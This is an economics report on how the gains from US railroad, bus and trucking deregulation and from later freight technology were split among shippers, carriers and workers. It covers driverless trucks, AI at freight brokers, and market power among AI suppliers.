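The losses add up to $2.7 billion to $4.1 billion a year in 1988 dollars, or a fifth to a half of what shippers gained from lower rates. This count probably misses some losers, such as managers, and non-union drivers whose unpaid waits grew longer. The labour-cost arithmetic put transfers at two-fifths to two-thirds of the fall in rates, and Belzer's comparison, once corrected, put them at 37 to 60 percent. Transfers therefore probably made up between a third and three-fifths of the fall. The upper end is more likely if Boyer and Burks are right, and the lower end if Ying is.

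The table leaves out the $5.3 billion a year that Winston and colleagues estimated LTL carriers had lost. If that figure is also in 1977 dollars, it comes to about $10 billion in 1988 dollars, and including it would make most of what shippers saved on rates a transfer from the carriers' owners. But the estimate assumes that carriers would have cut their costs under regulation too, even though regulation let them pass those costs on to shippers. The fall in the carriers' share prices also implies a far smaller loss.

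## Railroads, buses and Canadian trucking: why the split differed

Congress loosened its control of the railroads in October 1980, three and a half months after Carter signed the trucking Act. Shippers gained in both industries, but in rail the owners and the workers who kept their jobs gained too. Deregulation therefore does not always move money from union workers to customers, and the Teamsters' losses must have a more specific cause.

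### Railroads had waste to cut but no excess profit

The ICC had shielded truckers from competition, but it had mostly held the railroads back. Rose explains that it restricted mergers and the closing of lines rather than entry, and that its rate rules in the 1970s worked mainly as price ceilings. The railroads' share of intercity freight fell from 61 percent in 1940 to 35 percent in 1978. Their return on equity averaged 2.2 percent from 1970 to 1975, so they had no excess profits for competition to take away.

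But there was plenty of waste. *The Success of the Staggers Rail Act of 1980* (Winston, 2005) describes rules that gave a freight crew a full day's pay for traveling 100 miles and kept firemen on diesel locomotives, which have no fire to tend. Railroads also had to keep running lines that lost money.

The Staggers Rail Act let railroads sign private contracts with shippers and gave them much more freedom over rates. It also set time limits for the ICC's decisions on mergers and line closures. Between 1980 and 1985, according to Rose, revenue per ton-mile fell 18 percent after inflation and operating costs per ton-mile fell 23 percent, though a 1983 change in accounting rules made costs look lower. Net operating income was 160 percent higher in 1985 than in 1975, but nearly all of that rise came before the Act took effect. Income was $677 million in 1975, $1.75 billion in 1980, $2.69 billion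 in 1984 and $1.79 billion in 1985, when the railroad CSX took a special charge of $784 million.

The gains are clearer over a longer period. Winston reports that costs per ton-mile fell 69 percent between 1980 and 2002, and rates fell 65 percent. If a railroad spent $95 for every $100 it earned in 1980, the same freight in 2002 would have cost it $29.45 and brought in $35. Shippers would have received about 99 percent of the saving, and the railroad's profit on that freight would have risen only from $5 to $5.55. But Winston also reports that the large railroads were carrying about 65 percent more freight on 37 percent less track, so a similar profit per ton-mile gave their owners a much better return. Return on equity averaged less than 3 percent in the 1970s and 10.7 percent in the 1990s.

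Both declines partly reflect a shift towards coal and other bulk freight, which is cheap to move. Winston cites a survey in which Jerry Ellig attributes at least a third of the fall in rates to the Act, a reduction of a little over 20 percent. Deregulation lowered trucking rates by about as much.

Shippers did this well even though no large railroad entered the industry and mergers had left only four major US railroads by 1999. The most likely reason is that many shippers could use trucks instead, and truck rates were falling too.

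### Fewer railroad workers, on better pay

Union railroad workers who kept their jobs fared much better than Teamsters. Rose reports that real hourly earnings on the railroads rose 20 percent between 1975 and 1985. Employment at the large railroads, which had been falling 2 percent a year in the 1970s, fell 8 percent a year from 1980 to 1985, enough to eliminate about a third of the jobs in five years.

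A new trucking company could hire non-union drivers and soon undercut a Teamsters carrier, but a new railroad needed track before it could compete. Small non-union railroads did start up on lines that the big companies sold or abandoned, but *The Impacts of Deregulation on Railroad Labor* (Bitzan 1997) cites figures showing that the unionised share of the industry fell only from 83.2 percent in 1974 to 80.5 percent in 1988. Mergers may also have helped the unions. *Wages in Rail Markets* (Davis and Wilson 2002) estimates that a merger raised hourly pay by 7.5 to 15 percent on average.

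Higher productivity covered the cost of the railroads' raises. According to Rose's figures, freight moved per employee-hour rose 76 percent between 1975 and 1985. Hourly pay rose 20 percent, so the labour cost of moving a ton one mile fell by about a third (1.20/1.76 = 0.68). Truckload carriers already had only one driver per truck, so they had no surplus crew to remove.

Railroad workers also had their own labour relations statute, and job-protection rules made laying them off expensive. Railroads therefore paid many of them to leave through severance and early retirement, while displaced Teamsters got almost nothing.

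How much the remaining workers gained depends on the price index. Davis and Wilson find that railroad workers' real hourly compensation rose 43 percent from 1978 to 1994, while real manufacturing wages rose 13 percent. But they adjust for inflation with producer prices, which rose much more slowly than consumer prices. Adjusted for consumer prices, railroad compensation rose about 8 percent and manufacturing wages fell about 14 percent. With either index, railroad workers gained about a quarter relative to manufacturing workers, though the comparison is uneven because only the railroad figure includes benefits.

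MacDonald and Cavalluzzo (1996), in *Railroad Deregulation*, find that rail wages rose until 1985 and then fell substantially, so Rose's 20 percent is measured at the peak. Wayne Talley and Ann Schwarz-Miller find that deregulation cut the earnings of engineers and conductors by about 11 percent, but Bitzan estimates that it had raised them by nearly 49 percent by 1991. Bitzan assumes that without reform their pay would have kept falling by about 2.5 percent a year for another decade. They actually earned 4.8 percent less in 1991 than in 1973.

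Bitzan's results by job are more informative. Brakemen and switchmen, whose work engineers and conductors could take over with new equipment, had no measurable gain in pay. The unions generally bargained together, so if deregulation had only made them stronger or weaker, pay should have moved in much the same way in every job. The differences between jobs suggest that productivity determined who got a raise.

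Railroad workers as a group lost. Employment fell 60 percent between 1978 and 1994, and although hourly pay rose 43 percent, railroad workers' total pay fell by about 43 percent. Bitzan calculates that union train crews earned about 32 percent more a week than similar factory workers before reform, so a crew member who moved to a factory job at average pay would have lost about a quarter of their earnings. Bitzan also estimates that cheaper trucking had reduced union railroad employment by 7 to 11 percent by 1992, so trucking reform eliminated jobs on the railroads as well as at union trucking companies.

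### Shippers with only one railroad

Congress kept some protection for what it called captive shippers, those that could not switch to trucks or a second railroad. According to the Cato Institute, these shippers can appeal a rate above 180 percent of the haul's variable cost, the cost that changes with the amount carried. If that cost is $10 a ton, the shipper can appeal a rate above $18 a ton.

Power plants that burn coal are the main example, because coal is too bulky to truck long distances. Rose describes a study of the Powder River Basin in Wyoming, where two railroads each served part of the coalfield without competition. From 1980 to 1982 their rates averaged 53 percent above marginal cost, and the markup was highest for the utilities least able to cut back. In 1984 a second railroad, the Chicago and North Western, began competing for the same coal, and rates fell by as much as 30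 percent. A 30 percent cut would lower a rate of $1.53 per dollar of marginal cost to $1.07, removing almost all of the markup. Rose warns that the railroads may also have been hauling coal shorter distances, so competition may not account for the whole fall.

That second railroad was much harder to start than a trucking company. According to the Friends of the Burlington Northern Railroad, the Chicago and North Western needed ICC approval and a guarantee from Union Pacific to pay for rebuilding its lines and buying a share of the existing line. Burlington Northern, which already served the basin, objected.

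About 44 percent of US coal-burning plants are still served by only one railroad, according to the University of Maryland. Preonas (2023), in *Market Power in Coal Shipping and Implications for U.S. Climate Policy*, finds that railroads reduce their markups on coal when natural gas, the competing fuel, becomes cheaper. In a competitive market, cheaper gas would not change the markup, because the rate would already be close to the cost of the haul.

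Winston estimates that captive shippers pay about 20 percent more than others, which costs them $1.3 billion a year in 1998 dollars. Almost all of this goes to the railroads, since the economy as a whole loses only about $60 million. Winston argues that captive shippers are still better off than under regulation, and coal rates did fall faster than those for any other major type of freight between 1990 and 1996. But the gain could be small. If every shipper once paid $100 and the others now pay $80, a captive shipper charged 20 percent more than the others pays $96.

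Shippers pay less when a rival railroad is nearby, even if they never use it. Winston and Curtis Grimm found that a shipper 50 miles from another railroad paid about 16 percent less than one 100 miles away. A shipper close enough to build its own track to the rival can threaten to switch.

### Bus drivers and four other groups of workers

A new intercity bus operator, like a new trucking firm, needed vehicles and drivers but not track. Congress loosened the rules on intercity buses in 1982. Schwarz-Miller and Talley (1994), in *Motor Bus Driver Earnings in Regulated and Deregulated Environments*, studied drivers' pay from 1973 to 1990. Wages fell after deregulation for both union and non-union drivers, and the union premium did not shrink. Both groups earned about as much as similar workers outside transport, before and after deregulation.

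Unlike union truckers, bus drivers had no wage premium from regulation to lose. This may be because bus companies had little extra profit to share, since passengers could drive or fly if fares rose.

In a 1994 study, the economist Wallace Hendricks compared pay in trucking, railroads, buses, airlines and telephones, using survey data from 1968 to 1988. Hendricks looked at union premiums and also compared each industry's pay with pay in manufacturing. The second comparison matters for industries like the railroads, where almost everyone belongs to a union, so there are few non-union workers to compare with.

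Hendricks found, in Bitzan's summary, that workers in every industry except buses earned more than manufacturing workers, with railroad workers furthest ahead at over 38 percent more. After deregulation, the gap widened for railroad and telephone workers and narrowed for truckers, while the results for airlines and buses were mixed. When Hendricks adjusted for age, schooling and similar characteristics, truckers no longer earned more on average over the whole period, but pay still rose after reform in telephones and railroads and fell in trucking. Adjusting for union membership as well removed the railroad advantage, which suggests that it came from the unions.

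Hendricks concluded that trucking was the exception, and that in most of the other industries reform mainly let managers use labour more efficiently rather than weakening unions through competition. Peoples found that the number of jobs rose dramatically in trucking but fell dramatically on the railroads. A survey of people still working in the industry therefore makes railroad reform look better for workers than it was.

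### Canadian trucking

Canada had protected its truckers with similar entry limits but opened the industry later than the United States, so the recession of the early 1980s does not distort the results in the same way. According to *Productivity and Deregulation in the Canadian For-Hire Trucking Industry, 1985-1996* (Nolan, Ritchie and Rowcraft, 2010), the law no longer protected domestic routes from new carriers by 1988, and most analysts consider deregulation complete by 1993. Of the 100 largest carriers in 1990, 38 were gone by 1995, most through mergers or buyouts.

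The best-known estimate of who gained comes from Gill's *We Have Been Here Before*, a briefing for the Conference Board of Canada, a research organisation. Gill compared trucking with taxis, which kept their entry and price controls. Truck News' *The deal on deregulation* reports that truckers' productivity rose 1.7 percent a year between 1986 and 2003, while their prices rose 0.8 percent a year, less than inflation. It also reports the study's estimate that 87 percent of the productivity gains went into holding down prices.

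The article also says that truckers' input prices rose 2.6 percent a year, which does not fit the 87 percent. With productivity growing 1.7 percent a year, carriers that passed on all their gains would have raised prices 0.9 percent a year. Prices rose 0.8 percent, which would mean carriers passed on slightly more than they gained. A reader's comment under the article suggests that 2.6 percent was the increase in consumer prices, not in truckers' costs. The 87 percent would be right if input prices rose about 2.3 percent a year.

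Government figures are similar. Transport Canada's *Price, Productivity and Financial Performance in the Transportation Sector*, which covers carriers with annual sales of at least $1 million, estimates that by 1998 improvements since 1991 were saving carriers $2.2 billion a year and shippers $1.8 billion, or about 82 percent as much. Carriers passed on 95 percent of their cost reductions up to 1996 but kept more than half after that. Demand was strong in the late 1990s, and carriers with full trucks had less reason to cut rates. If the 87 percent is right, carriers probably did not keep that larger share for long.

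Most of the Canadian saving seems to have come from carriers using less labour, fuel and other running inputs, since Transport Canada reports that the prices of these inputs followed prices in the wider economy. Lower interest and tax rates also made trucks cheaper to finance. But these figures start in 1991, so they would not include any cut in drivers' pay when the market first opened.

### What decided the split

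Customers did well wherever they had another way to move their goods, even if no new company of the same kind had entered the market. Workers lost most where they had been paid more than they could earn elsewhere and cheaper workers could replace them. US truckload drivers in the Teamsters met both conditions. Railroad crews were also highly paid, but non-union rivals could not easily reach the railroads' customers, so the railroads saved money by employing fewer crew members.

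| Industry | Ease of entry | Main source of the saving | Who kept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US truckload | Very easy | Lower union pay, fuller trucks, direct routes | Mostly shippers |
| US less-than-truckload | Harder, because of terminals | Better networks, growth of non-union carriers | Mostly shippers; surviving union drivers kept much of their premium |
| Railroads, where trucks could compete | Very hard for a new railroad | Fewer workers and less track for each ton | Mostly shippers, with some for owners and remaining workers |
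| Railroads, captive coal | Very hard | The same | Railroads kept more until a second line arrived |
| Intercity buses | Fairly easy | Unclear | Unclear; drivers had no rent to lose |
| Canadian trucking | Easy from 1988 | Productivity, cheaper finance | Shippers, roughly 80 to 90 percent |

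## AI and automation in freight since deregulation

Trucking costs kept falling after deregulation as carriers and brokers adopted computers and, more recently, AI. By then, new carriers could enter most of trucking freely, and few truckload drivers still had a union premium to lose. In theory, shippers should therefore have received a larger share of these savings than of those from deregulation, and less should have come out of drivers' pay. Economists have measured these technologies' effects on truck use much better than their effects on rates or wages, so the evidence on who gained is weaker than it is for deregulation.

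### On-board computers

Carriers began putting computers in their trucks in the late 1980s. According to Chicago Booth's *The Wireless Revolution*, the type with the biggest effect sent the truck's position to its dispatcher and let the driver and dispatcher exchange short text messages. Without it, a dispatcher might not know where a truck was until the driver stopped to phone in. If a shipper in Memphis calls at noon with a load, a dispatcher who can see a truck unloading ten miles away can offer the driver the load before the truck heads home empty.

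In *Information, Decisions, and Productivity*, Hubbard estimated that by 1997 these computers had raised capacity utilisation, a measure of how fully carriers use their trucks, by 13 percent on the trucks that had them, enough for 100 trucks to do the work of 113. The gain was larger than in 1992, which suggests that carriers needed time to learn how to use the information. It also varied widely by type of haul. Across the whole industry the gain was 3 percent, which implies that trucks with the computers made up a little under a quarter of capacity. The rest might have gained less than 13 percent from them, since the carriers with the most to gain probably bought first.

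Hubbard puts the benefit in the billions of dollars, and FleetOwner's *Numbers tell the story*, a trade-press report on the study, puts it at nearly $16 billion. A 3 percent gain is worth $16 billion only if trucking costs about $530 billion a year, so the $530 billion must cover private fleets as well as for-hire carriers. The $16 billion estimate is too high if those costs include fuel, because a truck that hauls more freight still burns fuel on the extra miles. Even half that estimate would be large compared with the $18 billion a year that Morrison and Winston attributed to trucking deregulation.

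Hubbard measured truck use but not rates or pay, so we can only infer how this saving was divided. Most trucks still lacked the computers in 1997, so carriers that had them could probably keep most of the saving, less the cost of the equipment, until their rivals installed them too.

Drivers paid by the mile could earn more without a higher rate per mile. If better dispatching cut waiting time enough for the driver in the earlier example to cover 13 percent more miles, weekly pay would rise from $1,125 to about $1,271. That gain might not last, because higher pay would draw in new drivers and carriers could then let the mileage rate fall.

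The computers also let employers watch drivers more closely, for example by recording speed and idling time. Hubbard (1998), in *Why Are Process Monitoring Technologies Valuable?*, distinguishes the better driver incentives this creates from the computers' other benefit, better coordination of trucks. Baker and Hubbard (2002), in *Make Versus Buy in Trucking*, found that as the computers spread between 1987 and 1997, the features that improved drivers' incentives moved freight towards shippers' own fleets, while those that improved dispatching moved it towards for-hire carriers. Better dispatching probably favoured for-hire carriers because they have many customers, and so more loads to choose from when they know where their trucks are.

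A recorder produces a real saving if it prevents a crash by stopping a driver from speeding, but a transfer to the employer if the driver loses an unofficial half-hour break and gets no more pay. Neither study shows how much of each there was.

### AI and the brokers

Freight brokers spend much of their money on people who quote prices, find trucks and chase paperwork, and AI can increasingly do these tasks. On 12 February 2026 Algorhythm Holdings, a tiny company that until recently sold karaoke machines, said its SemiCab software was helping customers handle 300 to 400 percent more freight without a matching increase in staff. Shares in freight brokers and other logistics companies fell by 5 to 20 percent that day.

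A technology that cuts brokers' costs can also cut their value if competition lowers their fees by more. In the earlier example, a broker charges a shipper $2,000, pays the carrier $1,700, spends $200 on the work and keeps $100. If AI halves the broker's costs and nothing else changes, the profit doubles to $200. But if every broker and newcomer can buy the same software, they will compete for the load by cutting their fee. If the fee falls from $300 to $185, the broker's profit is $85. The broker's costs have fallen by $100 and its fee by $115, so shippers and carriers get the whole saving plus $15 of the broker's old profit.

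If investors expected this on every load, a broker would lose about 15 percent of its value. So the February fall is consistent with investors expecting AI to strengthen competition among brokers, as deregulation did among carriers. The fall is weak evidence about the technology itself, because the announcement came from a small company with a product to sell.

Brokers' results since then do not show a collapse in profits. Revenue at C.H. Robinson, one of the largest American brokers, rose 19.3 percent to $4.93 billion in the second quarter, according to StockStory's *C.H. Robinson Worldwide (NASDAQ:CHRW) Delivers Impressive Q2 CY2026* (2026). Its operating margin was 5.2 percent, about the same as a year earlier, so its operating profit must have risen by roughly $40 million. In the third quarter it earned $198.5 million, also up from a year earlier, according to dpa-AFX's *C.H. Robinson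 Worldwide Inc. Reveals Advance In Q3 Income* (2026).

A broker's steady margin doesn't show whether AI cut its costs, because freight rates rose in 2026 as drivers lost their licences, and a broker's revenue includes the money it passes on to carriers. Suppose the rate for the $2,000 load rises to $2,400 and the published margin stays at 5.2 percent, so the broker's profit rises from $104 to about $125. If the carrier takes the whole $400 increase, the broker's fee stays at $300 and its costs must have fallen from $196 to about $175, a saving that could have come from AI. If the carrier gets the same 85 percent as before, the fee rises to $360 and the broker's costs rise to about $235, which shows no saving.

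C.H. Robinson credits AI with raising its productivity. In October it introduced AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, which cut the time needed to quote a price for global freight from days to minutes, according to STAT Times' *C.H. Robinson launches AI agents to reduce global freight delays* (2026). Customers gain from the faster service even if they pay the same. The company's adjusted gross profit per tonne of air freight rose 28.5 percent in the third quarter, according to STAT Times' *C.H. Robinson reports air freight profit growth* (2026). Adjusted gross profit is roughly what remains after the company pays for transport, so it was keeping more on this freight, the opposite of what investors feared. But air freight is a small part of its business, and a shortage of cargo space could have the same effect as AI.

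Later moves in the shares had other causes. At the end of July, trucking and logistics shares were heading for their worst month in more than a year. Claims Journal's *Trucking Stocks Fall on Legal Risk in Worst Month Since Tariffs* (2026) attributes this to a recent legal decision, presumably the Supreme Court's ruling on brokers' liability for accidents. In October C.H. Robinson agreed to buy RXO, another of the largest brokers, for $5.8 billion in cash and stock. *C.H. Robinson’s $5.8B RXO acquisition aims to lead freight consolidation* (Fisher, 2026) describes the deal's potential to create a denser network and widen the use of AI. C.H. Robinson's shares fell, which Hindustan Times' *Why is CH Robinson stock down?* (2026) attributes to the price of the deal, new debt, paused share buybacks and the dilution of existing shareholders.

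The $5.8 billion purchase suggests that the buyer either doesn't expect AI to wipe out brokers' profits or hopes that a larger firm can keep its fees up. Shippers can still choose among many other brokers, so the merger alone probably won't stop them from getting a share of the savings through lower fees.

### Driverless trucks

A few driverless trucks now carry freight on public highways in Texas. *Aurora Driverless Tractor Trailer on I-45* (Herger, 2026) includes a video of one on the interstate between Dallas and Houston and describes such trucks as still rare. Aurora Innovation, which developed the truck, had driven 440,000 miles with its autonomous trucks by June 2026 (Paxton, 2026, *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*). Four human drivers cover about that distance in a year. Volvo and its partners also launched an autonomous service in Texas in the autumn (FleetOwner, 2026, *Autonomous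 notes*).

Aurora has published the prices it is aiming for. 中财网's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), a Chinese financial site's report on the company's second-quarter results, describes two ways of paying:

- For more than $2.00 a mile, Aurora hauls the load itself. It holds the operating licence, controls the truck and pays for the insurance.
- For more than $0.85 a mile, a carrier buys and manages its own trucks and subscribes only to the driving system and related services. Aurora plans to start moving customers to this arrangement in 2027.

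A human driver's pay and benefits cost about 97 cents a mile in 2023, according to the American Transportation Research Institute, the trucking industry's research body. A carrier that pays Aurora 85 cents instead would save 12 cents a mile, about an eighth of the driver's cost.

The carrier would gain more by running the truck for longer, because software can drive without stopping to rest. Aurora expects about $80 million a year in revenue from its full haulage service once it has 200 driverless trucks on the road, which it plans to have by the end of 2026. At $2.00 a mile, that is 200,000 miles a year per truck, while a driver who covers 2,250 miles a week for 50 weeks a year drives 112,500. If a truck costs its owner $50,000 a year, that is 44 cents a mile over 112,500 miles but only 25 cents over 200,000. The carrier would save another 19 cents a mile, for a total of 31 cents, or somewhat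 less if the truck wears out sooner.

As with on-board computers, the first carriers to use the system can probably keep most of their 31 cents, because a few hundred trucks cannot carry enough freight to lower the going rate. Competition among carriers should eventually pass the 31 cents on to shippers, but it can bring down the 85 cents only if another developer offers a similar system. Shippers would also gain some time on long routes, because a 1,000-mile trip takes 20 hours of driving at 50 miles an hour, and a driver working alone has to break that up with a long rest.

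For now, Aurora's investors are paying for much of the experiment. In the second quarter of 2026, the company had revenue of $2 million and a net loss of $270 million, and its operations used $225 million in cash. It expects 2027 revenue to be 150 percent higher than its rate late this year, according to FleetOwner. If that means 150 percent above the $80 million a year it expects from 200 trucks, revenue would reach $200 million, while operations would use about $900 million in cash a year at the current pace.

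Production may grow quickly. Roush, which fits Aurora's system to the trucks, aims to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026), and Aurora expects its new hardware to cost less than half as much as the old. Hirschbach Motor Lines plans to add 500 of the trucks to its fleet in 2027 and 2028, though in April it signed only a memorandum of understanding, which is usually less binding than an order. At 200,000 miles each, 200 trucks would do the work of about 360 drivers. The United States has roughly two million heavy-truck drivers, so driverless trucks can't yet have replaced a noticeable share of them.

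### Pay in an occupation that may disappear

Driverless trucks could raise drivers' pay before they replace many drivers. *Obsolescence Rents* (Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues, 2024) models an occupation that everyone expects to shrink at some unknown date. Each person works for two periods, young and old, and chooses an occupation when young. In each period, a new technology has a fixed chance of arriving and lowering pay in the occupation.

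Suppose other jobs pay $50,000 a year in both halves of a career, while in trucking there is a 30 percent chance that driverless trucks will have cut pay to $35,000 by the second half. If trucking also paid $50,000 today, nobody would choose it on financial grounds, because pay could fall but not rise. Fewer young people would become drivers, and the shortage would push up pay until it made up for the risk. That happens at about $52,650, because a driver who earns that now and has a 70 percent chance of earning the same later, and a 30 percent chance of earning $35,000, can expect to average $50,000 over the two halves. Cavounidis and colleagues call the extra $2,650 an obsolescence rent.

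Someone who is already in the second half of a career faces much less risk. At $52,650 trucking pays better than the alternative, and this person will retire before the loss arrives. The model captures the difference by giving each worker a chance π of being able to change jobs when old. Each worker also has a personal minimum, the pay at which trucking is just as attractive as other work. A young worker enters if that minimum is no higher than

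[w + δ(1 − π) × expected later pay] ÷ [1 + δ(1 − π)]

and an older worker who can move enters if it is no higher than w. Here w is today's pay and δ is the weight a worker puts on the future. Later pay may collapse, so its expected value is below w, and the young worker's limit is lower than the older one's. The model therefore predicts that pay rises, employment falls and the workforce ages, all before the technology arrives. When it does arrive, pay drops sharply, and for a while it falls below its eventual level because too many people are stuck in the occupation.

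Despite the name, only part of the extra pay is a rent. It compensates young drivers for a risk, but it is a real gain for drivers near retirement, who would have stayed for less. In a competitive market, carriers pass the cost on to shippers, who could pay more for freight for years before driverless trucks save them anything.

Cavounidis and colleagues tested the model on teamsters, the men who drove teams of horses before motor trucks replaced them. The United States had only about 10,000 registered trucks in 1910 but more than a million by 1920. Over that decade the number of teamsters fell 17 percent, from 421,983 to 350,657, and it then halved by 1930. Men who were 20 in 1910 were about two-thirds as likely to become teamsters as men who were 20 in 1900, while the oldest men were more likely to do so than before. Ordinary labourers showed no such pattern, so men in general had not become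 less willing to change jobs with age.

The evidence on pay comes from union wage scales in five cities. Compared with trades that had paid similar wages in the 1890s, horse-team drivers' pay rose 8.1 percent between 1913–16 and 1919, then fell 19.8 percent in one year. The fall is convincing, but the rise is only marginally significant. The rise also began in 1917, when the United States entered the First World War, so the war may explain it. Cavounidis and colleagues argue that the war did not greatly increase the amount of freight to haul, because rail freight was roughly flat from 1916 to 1920. But a wartime labour shortage could still have raised pay most in the lowest-paid trades, which included horse-team driving.

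Younger men adapted better after horse-team driving collapsed. Of those who left the occupation between 1920 and 1930, 12.8 percent of men aged 26 to 35 became truck or tractor drivers, compared with 4.9 percent of those aged 56 to 65. Older men more often became labourers or farmers.

To study more recent jobs, Cavounidis and colleagues used Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's 2013 estimates of the probability that computers would replace each of 702 occupations. They compared these estimates with changes in earnings and employment between 2005 and 2019 in the 301 largest occupations they could match. Their results imply that in an occupation certain to be computerised, weekly earnings grew 0.37 percent a year faster than in one with no risk, or about 5 percent over the whole period, while employment grew 3.5 percent a year more slowly. The same pattern held, with a smaller effect on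 earnings, in occupations that had been growing until 2013 and did not shrink much afterwards, which helps to separate the effect of fearing the technology from the effect of its arrival.

The gap in earnings could instead be due to rising state minimum wages and a tight labour market, which pushed up low pay in the late 2010s. Many of the high-risk occupations are low-paid. Controlling for workers' age, education and similar characteristics cut the estimated effect by more than half over the full period and left it statistically insignificant, though the effect remained from 2013 to 2019.

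| Occupation | Employment before the technology spread | Relative pay | Workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse-team drivers, 1910–20 | Fell 17% | Rose 8% by 1919 | Older |
| Dressmakers and hat-makers, 1900–10 | Rose 6%, but fell as a share of working women | No data | Older |
| Occupations at risk from computers, 2005–19 | Grew 2 to 3.5% a year more slowly | Rose 0.2 to 0.4% a year faster | Older |
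| Truck drivers since 2005 | Depends on the data source | Depends on the data source | Older |

The first version of *Obsolescence Rents* (Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues, 2023) examines dressmakers, women who made clothes to order before factory-made dresses took over. Their employment fell by almost half between 1910 and 1920. By 1910, the share of working women aged 25 who were dressmakers had already dropped from 8.6 to 5.0 percent, while the share among those over 55 had barely changed.

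The only prediction that the data on truck drivers clearly support is that the workforce will age. Between 2005–06 and 2015–18, men aged 30 to 45 became much less likely to take up truck driving, relative to similar occupations at little risk from computers, and most older men became more likely to. Under-thirties, who have the most to lose, behaved no differently from those in the comparison group. A chart in the 2023 version shows truckers' relative earnings starting to rise around January 2020, just as their relative employment drops, but other official surveys show stable or growing employment. The 2024 version omits the pay evidence because it is too weak. The raises of 2025 and 2026 do not help settle the question of pay, because the government was removing drivers from the road at the same time.

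The obsolescence rent in trucking may also be small. In the model, the rent disappears if workers can always change jobs, because a driver who can leave when driverless trucks arrive has little to fear from them. Truck drivers train for only a few weeks, and many truckload drivers leave anyway. The drivers with the most to lose are probably those with seniority at a union less-than-truckload carrier and owner-operators who still owe money on a $200,000 truck whose cab may no longer be needed.

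## Will AI's savings go to customers or to the firms that sell AI?

Competition among carriers can force them to pass on what they save with Aurora's driving system, but it cannot lower the 85 cents a mile that Aurora charges. An accounting firm or a call centre that buys an AI model is in the same position. Competition among AI sellers determines how much these firms pay for AI, and competition among the firms themselves determines how much of the remaining saving reaches their customers. People who disagree about who will gain are mostly looking at different markets, some at the firms that sell AI and others at the firms that use it.

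Those who expect customers to gain most argue that an innovator's advantage does not last. A firm with a better product or a cheaper process earns extra profit, and rivals copy or leapfrog it to win some of that profit, according to *How Schumpeterian Profits Create a Virtuous Cycle of Innovation* (Nicastro 2026), published by the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. If every firm in an industry can buy the same AI, none of them can keep the saving for long.

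Athey and Scott Morton (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* that AI is unlikely to make goods cheap if its suppliers face little competition, because a supplier with market power can raise its fees until they absorb most of the savings from AI.

### How much innovators kept in the past

The best-known number on the first side comes from the economist William Nordhaus. He estimated that innovators in US business outside farming kept about 2.2 percent of the total gains from innovation between 1948 and 2001, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research.

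The estimate combines two others, that innovators captured 7 percent of the gain in the first year and that their extra profit then shrank by 20 percent a year as patents expired and rivals caught up. If an invention saves the economy $100 a year forever, the innovator keeps $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second, $4.48 in the third and about $35 in all. Money received in the future is worth less today. At a discount rate of 9 percent a year, which reproduces Nordhaus's result, the innovator's profits are worth about $26 today and the whole saving about $1,210, so the innovator's share is 2.2 percent.

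An innovator's share of the total gain depends as much on how fast its profit disappears as on its first-year share. An innovator that kept 7 percent of the gain every year would end up with 7 percent of the total. One that started with half of the gain and lost only 10 percent of its profit a year would end up with about 24 percent.

Nordhaus's figure averages very different industries. NBER contrasts weather forecasting, where the knowledge is public and producers can keep almost none of the gains, with pharmaceuticals, where strong patents let them keep a large part. The average cannot show which of these industries AI will resemble. It also covers all innovating firms, without separating those that sell a technology from those that use it.

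Nordhaus also applied the estimate to the dot-com boom. He supposed that productivity growth in computing, software and telecommunications, then about 5 percent of the economy, had jumped from 5 to 15 percent a year after 1995. If the companies could keep 90 percent of the gain, their value should have risen by $6 trillion, close to the actual rise in their stock market value between 1995 and 2000. If they kept only the share that innovators had kept in the past, it should have risen by $400 billion. Nordhaus suggested that investors may have judged the technology correctly but overestimated how much of the gain the companies would keep. An investor in AI companies today could make the same mistake, though a company with no rivals might justify assuming the higher share.

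### What a seller without rivals can charge

Athey and Scott Morton model an economy that buys its AI from a single foreign supplier. The supplier can charge each firm a usage fee for each unit of AI and an access fee to use it at all. The buyers are many small firms selling slightly different products, and new firms enter until none makes more than a normal profit.

Suppose firms charge 25 percent more than their cost per unit. Without AI, a unit takes $10 of labour and sells for $12.50. With AI, it takes $2 of skilled labour plus a usage fee to the AI supplier. If several suppliers competed and providing the AI cost them $1 a unit, the fee would be about $1 and the product would sell for about $3.75. A single supplier could charge almost $8, because firms would return to their old methods only if the fee were higher. The product would still sell for about $12.50, and the supplier would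 collect nearly the whole saving. Competition among the firms wouldn't help their customers, because the firms would have almost no saving to pass on.

A monopolist may not always charge the most it can. Higher fees take money out of the economy, which reduces spending, and if that effect is strong enough the supplier earns more with a lower fee. The limit itself can also fall, because wages drop when AI replaces workers, and it becomes cheaper for a firm to go back to hiring them. If the old method now costs $9 a unit, the fee has to stay below $7, and the product sells for about $11.25. Customers save $1.25 a unit, but only because the displaced workers earn less.

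The access fee reduces the number of firms. Suppose each firm has fixed costs of $1 million a year and the supplier adds an access fee of another $1 million. Each firm now needs twice as much income above its unit costs to break even, so if customers spend the same total, half of the firms disappear. Customers then have fewer products to choose from, which with these numbers hurts them as much as a 19 percent price rise. The supplier also has to cut its usage fee to about $6.40, or firms would do better without AI. The price falls from $12.50 to about $10.50, just enough to offset the loss of variety.

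So in this example, customers end up neither better nor worse off than before, however the supplier divides its charges. A government cap of $6.40 on the usage fee would not help them if the supplier could respond with an access fee. Athey and Scott Morton conclude that regulators would have to control both fees.

The result depends on buyers having no alternative except their old methods. If a second supplier offers equally good AI at $3, no firm will pay the first one $8. Athey and Scott Morton accept that open models (which anyone can download and run), new entrants and fast followers might keep prices down. The assumption that fees leave the country may fit most other countries well, but it fits the United States badly because several of the largest AI suppliers are American.

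Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, are less pessimistic than Athey and Scott Morton about what a monopolist would do. In Jackson and Kanik's model, a single seller still produces less AI than competing sellers would, and total output is lower. But businesses replace workers with AI gradually, so the seller can sell more only by charging less. In Athey and Scott Morton's model, firms adopt AI completely or not at all, and once all of them have adopted it, a lower fee wins few extra sales. This difference explains much of the disagreement, and which model fits better probably varies by industry.

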